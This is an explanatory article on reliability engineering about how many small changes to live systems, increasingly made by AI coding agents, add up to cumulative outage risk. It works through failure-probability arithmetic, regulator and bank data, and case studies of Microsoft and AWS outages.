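# Cumulative risk from many small AI-made changes to production systems

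## How does a change reach production, and which steps do AI agents now take?

Cumulative risk from AI-made changes is the chance that many small changes to live software, each safe enough to pass inspection, together cause more or worse outages than anyone would expect from inspecting each one alone. It is a topic in reliability engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with keeping services running. It matters more now because AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with tools, write a large share of software changes. At some companies they also approve and release them.

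A production system is the live software, settings and infrastructure that users depend on. A change is any alteration to its code, configuration, data, permissions or infrastructure. Most changes are small, and most do no harm.

### One small change, from request to release

Suppose an online shop's checkout page sends a payment service a request to charge the customer's card, and waits up to two seconds for a response. This limit is called a timeout. Some card payments take three or four seconds, so a few customers see errors, and somebody asks for a timeout of five seconds.

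A request for a change usually begins as an issue, a ticket in the team's tracker, and whoever decides which tickets deserve work can stop the change at that point. AI agents have started to make some of these requests. Vercel (2026), a web hosting company, reports in its account of its 2026 conferences that agents at the business-data firm ZoomInfo analyse recorded customer calls and draft changes in response, while the product team decides what ships.

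Next, a developer or an agent edits the number and opens a pull request, which proposes the edit for checks and approval before it joins the main copy of the code. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a dataset of 932,791 agent-written pull requests up to August 2025, gives an example. Copilot, the coding agent of the code-hosting platform GitHub, received an issue, wrote a patch and submitted it with a description. A human reviewer commented, and Copilot made the correction and replied. Copilot now also reviews its own work and scans it for security holes and leaked passwords before any person looks at it, according to a summary of GitHub's blog by the aggregator Plushcap (2026).

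Automated tests then run on the proposed version, and a failing test blocks the change if the team has set up the project that way. The new timeout will almost certainly pass. These tests tend to replace the real payment service with a stand-in that answers at once, so they never wait two seconds, let alone five. The agent often writes tests along with the code. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), a survey of public activity on GitHub, found that 69% of merged pull requests from OpenAI's agent Codex touched a test file, against 48% for Anthropic's Claude Code.

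At review, someone compares the old and new versions and approves the change, rejects it or asks for more work. A careful reviewer of the timeout change would check what happens when the payment service hangs. If the shop takes 50 payments a second and each waits the full five seconds, 250 requests are waiting at any moment. Each request holds one connection, and the checkout has a pool of 300, so the reviewer approves the change.

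The reviewer may be an AI tool. Jengar (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Code Review Hits 60M Reviews*, reported in March that Copilot was handling more than one in five code reviews on GitHub. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, points out that an agent's pull request has to go through the same review and merge process as any other. That process does not always include a second person. Amplifying looked at 268 agent pull requests that projects had merged in the last days of July or in August 2026, leaving out small personal projects, and found that 56% had no human reviewer other than the author. The sample is small and has no matching figure for human-written changes, and a developer who set the agent its task may well have read the result. Even so, the agents differed widely. Nearly all of Copilot's changes had a human reviewer, while most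 of those from Codex and Devin, an agent from the company Cognition, were merged without one.

Merging adds the edit to the main copy of the code, but it doesn't reach users yet. Deployment puts the new version on the machines that serve them. In many teams, merging triggers deployment automatically, so nobody separately decides to release the change. The things that can stop it at this stage are mostly automatic, such as a failed build or a deployment freeze before a holiday. Larger services also use a staged rollout, which releases the change to successively larger parts of the system. The small first stage is called the canary, and software compares its errors and response times with those of the unchanged system. As long as the payment service stays healthy, a canary with the five-second timeout would probably look better than the old version because fewer payments would fail.

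After release, monitoring software tracks the same signals across the whole service and alerts the engineer on call when they go wrong. An incident is an unplanned disruption or degradation of a production system. The engineer often starts with a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier version or state. Vercel's *One full-stack platform for websites, apps, and agents* advertises a rollback that takes a single click. In June 2026 Vercel introduced an agent that can trace an incident to the deployment that caused it and recommend a fix. By default the agent has read-only access, and a person has to approve the fix.

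After service is restored, the team writes a postmortem, which describes the incident, its causes and the planned repairs. The deployment also counts towards the team's change failure rate, the share of deployments that cause a failure needing immediate repair. This measure works best when one deployment is clearly to blame, as with a mistyped number, and less well when a failure has several causes.

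### Routes that skip the pull request

The timeout change might have skipped all of these steps. Many companies keep such values in a configuration system outside the code, where an engineer can change them from a web page in seconds. Feature flags, which turn a behaviour on or off without a new deployment, work the same way. The speed is deliberate, so that engineers can switch off a broken feature in an emergency without waiting for tests and a build. But it also lets a wrong value reach every server at once, without first going through tests or a canary.

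Changes to data, permissions and infrastructure can reach production by other routes. A script that corrects a million customer records runs directly against the live database, and restoring the earlier version of the program does not restore the records. An administrator may grant a permission through a form. Teams can describe their servers and networks in text files, using a tool such as Terraform, and review edits to those files like any other code, but an engineer in a hurry can usually still make changes directly in the cloud provider's control panel. Controls on these routes vary widely between companies. Some put configuration through the same stages as code, and others rely on the judgment of whoever has access.

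Agents are gaining access to these routes as well. Vercel's *Agentic Infrastructure* argues that manual Terraform work and clicks in a control panel interrupt an agent's working loop, and that agents need to deploy through commands and programming interfaces instead. This is sensible for an agent that builds and tests its own work. But the manual steps also slowed changes down, and where a route had few formal checks, that delay probably helped limit how many changes reached production.

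### Degrees of autonomy

How much of the path an agent handles varies between companies and between changes within the same company. *Agentic Much* (2026), a study of coding agent adoption in GitHub projects, describes a range from a developer who approves every action to an agent that takes a bug report and submits a complete pull request. The range extends a little further for live systems, and it helps to distinguish four degrees of agent involvement.

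At the lowest level of autonomy, the agent suggests an action and a person carries it out. Vercel's incident agent is close to this by default, since it can inspect systems but not change them.

At the next degree up, the agent writes the whole change and a person approves it. *AIDev* is one example. Another is the set of Copilot automations that GitHub showed in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *GitHub Universe* that these can learn from their own results and propose changes for developers to approve. The person makes a single decision about finished work, and that decision is only as good as their reading of it. Reviewers still have a lot to read. Rojas notes that about 87% of agent-started pull requests on GitHub alter more than one file, compared with 79% of other pull requests.

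Software also approves some of the changes that agents write. Arthur Viegers of Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent, told Vercel's London conference that Shopify and Amplitude automatically review and merge 60–70% of low-risk pull requests with no developer time, while a two-line change to authentication (the code that checks who a user is) still goes to a person. Cursor has an interest in that figure, but the arrangement is plausible, and the authentication example shows that these companies do not assume a short change is safe. Much depends on how accurately changes are sorted by risk. Viegers argued that the better an agent can assess the risk of a change, the more freely it may run, which means the agent's own assessment helps determine how closely anyone checks its work.

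At the highest degree, the agent acts directly on the live system, issuing the commands itself to restart a service, change a setting or deploy a version. Vercel offers more than 200 commands that let an agent operate its entire platform. On the same London panel as Viegers, André Balleyguier of Anthropic proposed judging each such action by how reversible it is and by its blast radius, the part of a system or its users that one failure can affect.

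An autonomous change is one that an AI agent writes and carries towards production without a person deciding each step. A change still counts as autonomous if a person approves it once near the end, though that approval matters a good deal for safety. Bots have proposed routine updates to software libraries for years, but Li and colleagues describe these older tools as rule-based, with well-defined triggers and a narrow scope. AI agents, by contrast, can attempt nearly any change a person can describe.

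### How many changes agents make

The broadest count comes from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the company's yearly tally of platform activity. More than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That came to 110 million pull requests, about six times the March number. GitHub counts only agents it can detect, so the true share is probably higher.

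These figures imply about 18 million agent-started pull requests in March, out of a total near 108 million, and a total of up to 275 million in September. Pull requests with no detected agent seem to have grown too, from about 90 million to as many as 165 million, though undetected agents may account for part of that growth. Either way, the total at least nearly doubled in six months, so agents have not simply taken over a fixed amount of work from people.

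Amplifying, which counts only public projects, found a lower share in its December edition, where 17.8% of 1,990 recent pull requests carried an agent's mark. GitHub's totals generally include private projects, which may explain some of the gap, and Amplifying can only detect agents that leave a public trace. Its weekly counts for Copilot and Google's agent Jules also fell by 99% or more within four weeks, which looks much more like a failure to detect them than a collapse in use. An earlier Amplifying count, covering October and 32 programming languages, gave 30.1%. Adoption was already broad before the summer surge. *Agentic Much* estimated that between 22% and 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects were using coding agents in February 2026.

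Pull requests are proposals, though, and many never reach a live service. Deployments are closer to production. Vercel announced in June 2026 that agents triggered more than half of the deployments on its platform, up from less than 3% six months earlier. By the autumn, its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, put the share at 60%. The profile *Guillermo Rauch* on CEOInterviews.AI also records his statement that Vercel had handled 1.5 billion deployments in ten months, or about five million a day.

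Vercel's five million deployments a day almost certainly include previews as well as releases to users. For every commit (a saved set of edits), Vercel creates a preview, a working copy at its own web address where developers can try the change before release. An agent that tries six versions of a page before settling on one may produce six previews and a single release. The share of agent-made changes that reach users is therefore less certain than the headline figures from GitHub and Vercel suggest, though it is clearly large and was small a year ago.

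Nearly every check along the path examines one change at a time. Suppose that, while the new timeout is waiting for release, an agent working for another team proposes to cut the checkout's connection pool from 300 to 200 to save memory. Its reviewer does the same calculation with the current timeout and finds that 50 payments a second, each holding a connection for up to two seconds, need at most 100 connections, so the reviewer approves the change. Weeks later, with the new timeout live, the payment service hangs. The checkout now needs 250 connections but has only 200, and customers can no longer pay, even though both reviewers reasoned correctly from the information they had.

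People also make pairs of changes like this, and did so long before agents existed. Agents affect how many changes are made and how many are under way at once. Most oversight covers one change at a time, but some of the risk comes from the changes combined. The open questions are how large this cumulative risk is and who or what could monitor it.

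## How can many low-risk changes add up to a high risk?

The checkout broke only because two changes interacted, but risk also builds up when changes don't interact. Each change has some small chance of causing a failure by itself, so a company that makes enough changes will have failures regularly, however careful it is with each one. We can use simple arithmetic to calculate how large this effect is and how much safer each change has to become as agents make more of them.

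### Adding up small probabilities

If a company makes N changes, each with the same probability p of causing a failure, the expected (average) number of failures is N × p. A company that makes 100 changes a day, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a failure, should expect 0.1 failures a day, or three in 30 days.

The chance of at least one failure takes another step. A single change goes well with probability 1 − p. If the changes are independent, so that the failure of one makes the failure of another neither more nor less likely, all N go well with probability (1 − p)^N, which is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one fails is the remainder:

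1 − (1 − p)^N

If an AI makes 100 changes a day and each has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure on a given day is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. Over 30 days and 3,000 changes, the chance rises to about 95%. A reviewer who approves all 3,000 changes would be right about 99.9% of the time, but the company would still average three failures a month.

*RESID* (2011), a paper on software reliability, uses the same formula to calculate the chance of a bug in a chunk of code from the chance of a bug in one line, and it also assumes independence. Real changes often aren't independent, but the average number of failures is still N × p, because averages add up whether or not the failures have a common cause. Suppose failures arrive ten at a time because ten agents relied on the same mistaken fact. The company would still average three failures a month,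 but they would come in groups of ten about every three months.

If some changes are riskier than others, the expected number of failures is the sum of all the changes' failure probabilities, and p is the average of those probabilities.

If the number of changes grows k times, the probability p that each change causes a failure has to fall to p/k to keep the expected number of failures the same.

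| Changes a day | Chance that each one fails | Chance of at least one failure in a day | Expected failures in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% | 3 |

Smaller improvements would not stop failures from increasing. If the company made 1,000 changes a day and cut p from 0.1% to 0.05%, it would have 15 failures a month instead of the original three. GitHub's pull requests nearly doubled, if not more, between March and September 2026. If changes to live systems grew as fast, each would have to be about half as likely to fail in September as in March for users not to notice a difference.

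The usual measures of software delivery don't show this problem. The change failure rate is a ratio, and so is the newer rework rate, which compares unplanned repair deployments with all deployments (RedMonk, 2025). The company that halved p while making ten times as many changes would report half its previous change failure rate, even though it would have five times as many failures.

Banks track a similar ratio, the percentage of changes that cause incidents, according to the Basel Committee's *Information and communication technology (ICT) risk management* (2026), a survey by an international forum of banking supervisors. One bank said at the committee's industry event that it had made over 5 million changes in 2025 while significantly reducing its failure rate. The committee gives neither the rate nor the bank's earlier volume, so readers can't tell whether the total number of failures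 fell. Even at a 0.1% failure rate, 5 million changes would cause 5,000 failures a year, or about 14 a day.

### A million changes at British financial firms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, has published figures that can be used to test this arithmetic. For *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), the FCA analysed more than a million changes that a sample of banks, insurers and other firms made to their live systems in 2019. It asked 23 firms for summary figures and four more for their complete logs of changes and incidents. These changes were made before AI agents wrote software on any scale, so the data can show how risk adds up but not how risky an agent's changes are.

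The FCA found that 1.6% of changes resulted in an incident, and concluded that the industry generally managed change effectively. There were still 13,767 incidents. The average firm made 35,000 changes in the year, or about 96 a day, so the imaginary company above is a realistic size, but its failure probability is only a sixteenth of the rate the FCA found. At 1.6%, a company making 100 changes a day should expect 48 incidents a month.

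The firms classed nearly 68,000 changes as major, meaning high risk or high impact. These usually needed approval from managers and a change advisory board, but they still caused 2,600 incidents, a rate of 3.8%. All the other changes failed only about 1.2% to 1.4% of the time, but they were far more numerous and caused 11,167 incidents, or 81% of the total. Halving their failure rate would have avoided about 41% of all incidents, while making every major change perfectly would have avoided 19%.

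The published figures are not fully consistent. At a rate of 1.6%, 13,767 incidents imply about 860,000 changes, well short of a million. An annex to the review also mentions nearly 20,000 incidents resulting from change. The FCA doesn't explain these differences, but it may have averaged the firms' separate rates or used different groups of firms for different totals. If 20,000 is the right total, the share from other changes rises to 87%, so the main result holds with either total.

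A more serious limitation is that the count gives every incident equal weight. The FCA included failures of components that had not yet affected any service, and only 14% of the incidents affected customers. It also didn't publish the severity of incidents from major changes separately. If major changes tended to cause worse incidents, the other changes would account for less than 81% of the harm. Changes of all kinds caused 24% of the incidents that firms rated as high severity, compared with 7.4% of all customer-facing incidents, so a failed change seems to have a fair chance of causing a severe incident.

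### Newer figures

The newer official statistics are less useful for estimating p because they include the number of incidents but not the number of changes. Financial firms in the EU reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). The firms had to attribute each incident to one or more of five broad causes, such as system failure, process failure or human error. A bad change could fit any of those three, and no category covers changes alone.

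The Basel Committee asked banking authorities in 12 jurisdictions about the most frequent root causes of non-malicious incidents from 2022 to 2024. Eight of them named gaps in change control, more than named any other cause. Because this result counts regulators' answers, it gives little indication of how many incidents were caused by changes. The committee defines such a gap as a change made without proper authorisation, review and rigour. That definition doesn't obviously cover a change that passed a proper review and failed anyway, which is the kind that matters most for cumulative risk.

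The FCA reported in March 2026 that suppliers and other third parties had recently been the top root cause of incidents at the firms it regulates. Some third-party incidents also begin with a change, and in the 2019 data changes at the third party accounted for 22% of them. From 18 March 2027, UK firms will report incidents under new rules in the FCA's *Operational incident and third party reporting* (2026). The rules should make the incident data more consistent, but someone would still have to count the changes separately.

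The nearest newer equivalent is *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026), which examined 175,000 changes at one Dutch bank, ING, between November 2022 and October 2023. About 2.4% of them caused an incident in the top two of the bank's five priority levels. On average, the bank made roughly 480 changes a day, and 11 or 12 of them caused such an incident. At that volume, the chance of at least one such incident in a day is practically 100%, so the bank can learn only from the number and severity of incidents.

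ING's rate is higher than the FCA's 1.6%, even though ING's leaves out low-priority incidents. Companies differ in what they log as a change, and the researchers could link a change to an incident only if the incident's record named the change, so the higher rate doesn't show that ING was worse at making changes.

The estimate of p also depends heavily on what counts as a failure. *RippleGUItester* (2026), a paper on software testing, traces 97,347 pull requests merged into the Firefox web browser between May 2019 and January 2025. Of these, 12.2% introduced a new bug despite testing and code review, and the true figure is probably higher because some bugs are never found. Most of those bugs presumably never caused anything like an outage. So a 5% failure rate for agents' changes could be excellent if it refers to bugs but alarming if it refers to incidents.

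### The case for many small changes

Many software engineers would object that frequent small changes reduce risk, contrary to what the arithmetic suggests. They argue that a small change is easier to understand, so its author and reviewer overlook less, and easier to test, because fewer things can go wrong. If it fails anyway, the team can find the cause easily, because little else has changed, and can undo it without losing other work. A company that often releases small changes should therefore have fewer and shorter failures than one that saves them up for a big release, even though its N is much higher.

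Experience supports much of this. *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* (Savor, Douglas and colleagues, 2016) compares two ways of releasing the same software. OANDA, a currency-trading company, released changes to its system many times a week. Several banks ran rebranded copies of the system but did not allow continuous updates, so each of their releases bundled thousands of changes. When one of these releases failed, the cause was much harder to isolate, and the developers who had to find it were already working on software several generations newer.

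Coordinating Facebook's large weekly release by hand similarly became unsustainable, according to the company's *Rapid release at massive scale*, and between April 2016 and April 2017 it moved its website to near-continuous releases. Bankers at the Basel Committee's event also favoured "micro-changes" over a single large release.

The FCA found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had higher change success rates, but this is limited evidence that releasing this way is safer. The regulator's measure combined the number of incidents per change with their severity, their duration and whether customers noticed them, so a firm could score well while having more incidents in total. The firms that released often also tended to have more automation and less old technology, either of which might explain the result. Firms that did more of their work using DevOps, where the people who build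 software also run it, had a slightly higher failure rate, though the FCA considered the sample too small for a firm conclusion.

Whether splitting work up lowers the number of failures depends on how quickly risk falls with size. Suppose a company has W lines of code to alter and releases them in changes of b lines each, so that N = W/b. If the risk of a change is proportional to its size, then p = c × b for some constant c, and the expected number of failures is

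(W/b) × (c × b) = c × W

If a change's risk is proportional to its size, splitting a large change into ten equal parts leaves the expected number of failures the same. Splitting reduces that number only if each part is less than one-tenth as risky as the original change.

Old data from telephone-switching software suggest that splitting a large change into many small ones may not reduce the total risk. In *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, Purushothaman and Perry found that fewer than 4% of one-line changes introduced an error, compared with nearly 50% of changes of more than 500 lines. The one-line changes were at least 500 times smaller but, if their error rate is taken as 4%, only about 13 times safer. 500 of them would then introduce 20 errors, while a single 500-line change has roughly an even chance of introducing any.

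That comparison favors the large change, which counts only once even if it contains several errors. The one-line changes in the data were also complete jobs, not pieces of larger ones. And Purushothaman and Perry counted an error only when somebody later repaired the same lines, so they missed any damage elsewhere in the program. Their numbers give reason to doubt that smaller changes will mean fewer errors overall, though they don't prove that splitting work up makes things worse. I expect small batches to help mainly by making diagnosis and repair quicker.

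### What the case for small changes assumes

The argument compares two ways of delivering the same work. In the formula above, the size of each change cancels out but the amount of work, W, remains. Agents can split a job into smaller pieces, but they can also increase W by doing jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, such as the minor requests that sit in a team's tracker for years. The growth on GitHub looks more like added work than the same work split into smaller changes, since agents' pull requests are somewhat more likely than others to alter several files.

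Failures also add work. Purushothaman and Perry estimated that roughly 40% of the changes made to fix bugs introduced further bugs. If every fix carried that risk, each original error would lead on average to another two-thirds of an error (0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 and so on) before the repairs were finished. Some changes are also hard to split into smaller ones. Firms told the FCA that this was true of changes made to meet new regulations, because their specifications varied and their deadlines were fixed.

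A team also needs time to see what each small batch does. DORA's *Working in small batches*, guidance from a Google research programme on software delivery, recommends units of work that a team can complete independently and quickly, with fast feedback. If changes are spread evenly over a day, one arrives every 14 minutes at 100 a day and every 86 seconds at 1,000 a day. If a fault takes an hour to appear, the team has about four later changes to rule out at the slower rate and about 42 at the faster one. At the faster rate, the team has to search through many changes for the cause, much as it would after a big release. Large companies spread their changes over many services, which helps as long as those services really are separate.

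Savor and colleagues list that separation among the requirements for continuous deployment, which they say needs loosely coupled software, in which one part depends little on the others. Release engineers at the two companies also looked for updates that might interact, such as two that needed opposite settings of the same parameter. Facebook still had difficulty with configuration changes that spanned several groups, because a change that seemed reasonable within one group could have bad effects elsewhere. Firms in the FCA's review likewise named dependence on other projects as the most consistent risk factor in their high-risk projects.

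The break-even rule leaves out failures of this kind, in which two changes conflict. Among 100 changes there are 4,950 possible pairs, and among 1,000 there are 499,500, so ten times as many changes make about a hundred times as many pairs. Most pairs touch unrelated parts of a system and could never conflict, so the number of conflicts may be small. But if a company made ten times as many changes and each was ten times safer, its single-change failures would stay level while it could still see more failures like the one at the checkout.

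### More failures, or worse ones?

Facebook's records give the best reason to doubt that serious failures must grow with volume. Savor and colleagues studied the company from 2008 to 2014, while its development staff grew 20-fold and its code 50-fold. Employees logged more than 4,750 failures at three levels of severity. For every additional 10,000 deployments in a month, the trend lines show about 61 more low-priority failures, 13 more of medium priority and four more critical ones. Minor failures rose roughly as N × p would predict, but the researchers, some of whom worked at Facebook, describe the number of critical failures as almost constant.

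However, Facebook's growth came from hiring. Output per developer stayed roughly constant, averaging 3.5 updates a week. Developers tested their own updates and took turns on call to deal with problems, so the number of people who understood the changes grew along with the number of changes. With agents, the same engineers may have to be responsible for ten times as many changes, and it's an open question whether critical failures would stay flat.

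If s is the average harm from one failure, the expected harm is N × p × s, and a company can lower s by recovering faster. Ten six-minute outages cause the same downtime as one hour-long outage. DORA's 2025 report suggested that some organisations accept more instability because they can recover quickly, perhaps without planning to. Their performance rose despite greater instability, which the report interpreted as "a form of risk compensation" where a company's internal platform makes recovery fast and easy. This is reasonable when a failure makes a page load slowly, but it works less well when a payment goes out twice, because restoring the software doesn't bring the money back.

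An average also hides rare disasters. Of the major incidents that the European Supervisory Authorities counted in 2025, 32% affected no transactions and another 26% affected fewer than 1,000, while 30 incidents, about 1%, affected more than a million. Those incidents had many causes, including a power cut across Spain and Portugal, so the percentages can't be applied to software changes. But suppose that one failure in 100 is very large. A company with three failures a month would have a very large one about every three years. With 30 a month, it would have one about every three months, and recovering quickly from the other 99 would do little to make up for it.

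### The harm from changes not made

The simplest response would be to make fewer changes, but that can cause harm too, and a change failure rate doesn't include it. If a company is attacked because it put off a security fix, or runs short of capacity because it put off enlarging a database, it records an attack or a capacity problem rather than a failed change. The banks that refused continuous updates from OANDA avoided some risk, but Savor and colleagues report that bugs that irritated the banks' clients went unfixed for many months.

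The FCA's figures on emergency changes illustrate the balance between the risk of making changes and the risk of delaying them. Firms made over 33,000 emergency changes in 2019, including urgent security patches and repairs during major incidents. About 1.5% of them, or roughly 500, caused a new incident. Holding back all the emergency changes would have avoided those incidents but left tens of thousands of urgent problems in place for longer. The regulator also found that firms with more old technology had more failed changes, and that the firms with the lowest proportion of changes causing incidents spent 50–75% of their technology budgets on change. These are only correlations, but they fit the idea that postponing maintenance makes later changes riskier.

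A change is worth making when its expected benefit exceeds the probability of failure times the harm a failure would cause. Suppose a security fix has a 1% chance of causing an outage that costs £100,000, which is an expected cost of £1,000. If leaving the hole open for another month carries a 0.5% chance of a £2 million theft, the expected cost of waiting is £10,000, and the fix should go out at once. A new colour for the checkout button, with the same outage risk, would have to earn more than £1,000 to be worth making. A company that halved its number of changes without considering the purpose of each would be as likely to delay the security fix as the new button colour.

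## How do changes that are harmless alone combine into an outage?

The online checkout broke only because the longer timeout and the smaller connection pool were both live when the payment service hung. This is an interaction failure, an outage that no single change could have caused alone. Checking each change more carefully helps less here than with ordinary mistakes, because neither change was a mistake on its own.

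Many interaction failures involve a latent defect, a fault already in production that does nothing until some event, called the trigger, sets it off. The trigger is often a change that would have been harmless in a system without the defect. A better test might have caught the change that introduced the defect, whereas in the checkout example both edits were correct, so there was no faulty change to catch. But on the day of release the two cases look the same, since every check passes and users notice nothing.

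### Counting the combinations

Each of n changes can combine with n − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of possible pairs is

n(n − 1)/2

Ten changes make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of changes.

Modular design makes most of these pairs irrelevant. It divides software into parts that communicate only in a few fixed ways, so a change inside one part should not affect the others. Suppose a company spreads 100 changes evenly over 20 separate services. Each service receives five changes, which make ten pairs, so the company has 200 pairs to worry about instead of 4,950. If it later spreads 1,000 changes evenly over 200 services, it has 2,000 pairs, ten times as many. If agents make those 1,000 changes to the original 20 services, the number rises to 24,500. Making more changes is much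 less dangerous when the system grows at the same rate and the new parts really are separate.

Services share components such as a database, a login system or a network gateway. If ten of the company's 100 changes affect a component that every service uses, each of those ten could conflict with any of the other 99 changes, so these ten alone create 945 pairs that could conflict. Large outages tend to involve shared components, partly because failures elsewhere stay small.

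Changes also stay in production after their release, so a new one can conflict with one that a colleague made months ago. If the company makes 100 changes today to a system that already contains 10,000 earlier ones, today's changes form 4,950 pairs with each other and a million with the older ones. The number of pairs overstates the risk, because testing a new change on the current system tests it with all 10,000 earlier changes at once, and most conflicts will show up immediately. The conflicts that escape need a condition that was absent from the test, like the hung payment service.

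These counts give the number of opportunities for conflict. Forecasting failures would also require knowing the share of pairs that conflict, which differs from one system to another. Some failures involve more than two changes.

### A dormant defect and an ordinary busy day

Most users lost access to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email and calendar service, at 16:20 UTC on 12 November 2026, and many other Microsoft 365 services failed with it. The disruption lasted until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of the company's final report. In that report, Microsoft (2026) attributed the outage to a latent Windows defect on its network gateway servers, which pass users' requests to Exchange Online. The defect was only in a configuration that Exchange Online used, not in the standard version of Windows.

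In July, a Microsoft update that fixed an earlier problem introduced the defect. Microsoft released the update gradually over several weeks and then ran it worldwide for more than three months without trouble, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), which quotes the company's preliminary report. The defect involved locks, which let one process at a time use a shared resource while the others wait. Under heavy load, so many processes were waiting that they used up the server's processor time and memory. Microsoft's load tests missed this because the problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and the tests had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer, according to Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026).

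Three conditions then coincided. Planned maintenance had taken some of the gateway servers out of use. Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had moved its traffic onto the Exchange Online gateways about 15 hours before the main outage. Microsoft runs two independent gateway systems so that a service in trouble on one can switch to the other. Finally, North American traffic reached its peak. Microsoft said in the final report that these conditions were within normal limits, even in combination, and would not have disrupted anything without the defect.

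Conditions like these multiply each other's effects. According to the preliminary report, nearly 14% of capacity was missing. That report attributed the loss to an unrelated issue from the previous day, while the final report attributes it to planned maintenance. With 14% of servers gone, each remaining server carries about 16% more traffic. If Teams had also increased total traffic by 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration, each remaining server would have carried about 40% more than usual before the daily peak began.

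Microsoft's safety mechanism then spread the failure. When a server stopped responding, the system automatically sent its traffic to healthy ones. This works well when the fault is isolated to one server, but here the healthy servers had the same defect, and each failure left more work for the rest. If half the servers fail, the survivors must carry twice their usual load, and if 80% fail, five times. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive. Microsoft separates its infrastructure into groups called capacity units, which should have kept the failure from spreading between regions, but what the company called "a separate issue" stopped that separation from working. Because the defect was several months old, engineers could not quickly remove it with their usual rollback.

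Only two of the contributing factors, the July update and the maintenance, were changes in the usual sense. Software switched the Teams traffic automatically, and the peak came from ordinary users at work. Someone who had listed every pair of recent changes would have found at most half of the combination, and would probably have left out the July update because it was too old.

It would be fair to call this a single bad update that failed late. Removing the defect would have prevented the outage, whereas cancelling the maintenance might only have postponed it until another busy day with too few servers. On this view, the July update is one of the N × p failures that any company should expect, and better load tests are the remedy. But p is hard to measure, because any change failure rate calculated before November would have counted the update as a success. A company could accumulate many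 such defects while its statistics stayed the same or even improved.

On 13 November, Microsoft said that the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. The company had not yet finished its investigation, and that day it attributed the outage to an issue from an earlier network capacity upgrade, which differs from the account in its later reports. Still, nothing in the later account of the defect and its triggers gives a reason to doubt the statement about agents.

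### A check that went out of date

The reviewer who approved the smaller connection pool relied on a timeout that was about to change. Automated processes can make the same mistake much faster. An automated process at Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), made it on 19 October 2025, and the resulting failures disrupted services in the Northern Virginia region for more than 14 hours.

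The fault was in the system that maintains the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the DNS Planner regularly makes a new plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies work independently so that updates continue if one fails.

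The outage began with an unlucky sequence of events:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and started to update DynamoDB's addresses. Unusually long delays then held it up.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every address.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the result was no longer true.
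4. The second Enactor had finished its updates and was deleting plans much older than its own. It deleted the old plan that had just come back into force, which left DynamoDB's main address with no machines behind it.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

Engineers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. Applying a plan and deleting an old one were both routine, and AWS had presumably done each many times. A test could have revealed the problem only if it ran two Enactors together and one happened to be slow at exactly the wrong moment.

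The risk of faults like this depends heavily on the number of changes. If a company makes ten times as many changes and each takes as long as before, about a hundred times as many pairs will overlap in time. Slower changes also overlap more, because others have longer to start and finish meanwhile. Both effects apply to people and agents as much as to Enactors. A developer might read a setting on Monday, write a change that relies on it and release the change on Thursday, after someone else has altered the setting. The usual defence is to repeat the check immediately before acting and make sure nothing can change in between. Programmers can build this into a database transaction, but it is much harder to build into a three-day review.

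### Valid changes and old assumptions

Valid changes can combine to cause an outage even when no process is slow. On 29 October 2025, a global outage affected Azure Front Door, the Microsoft service that many websites use to receive visitors' requests and deliver their pages. Customers had made a sequence of valid changes to their settings, which together produced incompatible metadata (internal records about those settings) across two versions of Microsoft's system. This explanation comes from a summary of Microsoft's findings in *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption*, a notice from Cambrionix, a company whose own services run through Front Door. The disruption lasted more than eight hours. It affected Microsoft 365, the gaming network Xbox Live and thousands of customers' websites, according to the software news site InfoQ (2025).

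Two versions of a program can each work correctly and still produce a bad record together. In a simplified example, the old version stores a time limit in seconds and the new version stores it in milliseconds. Each reads its own records correctly. But if a customer sets the limit under the old version and edits another setting under the new one, the new version may save the record in its own format with the old number, so a limit of five seconds becomes five milliseconds. Making both edits under the same version would have done no harm. The order of changes matters too. If order counts, ten changes form 90 sequences of two instead of 45 pairs.

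Any company that replaces its software gradually will run two versions at once for a while. Its engineers may test each version thoroughly and still not test what happens when a customer moves between them partway through a series of edits. Releasing more often creates more of these periods, though each may be shorter.

Accounts of the Front Door outage don't entirely agree. In a review quoted by InfoQ, Microsoft blamed "an inadvertent tenant configuration change" (a tenant is one customer's account), which sounds more like a single mistake than a combination of valid changes. The account in the Cambrionix notice is probably closer to the mechanism, because it is more specific and resembles what happened to the same service 20 days earlier. Microsoft said that in the earlier incident, someone cleaning up stuck customer metadata by hand bypassed a layer of protection, and incompatible metadata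 spread through the system.

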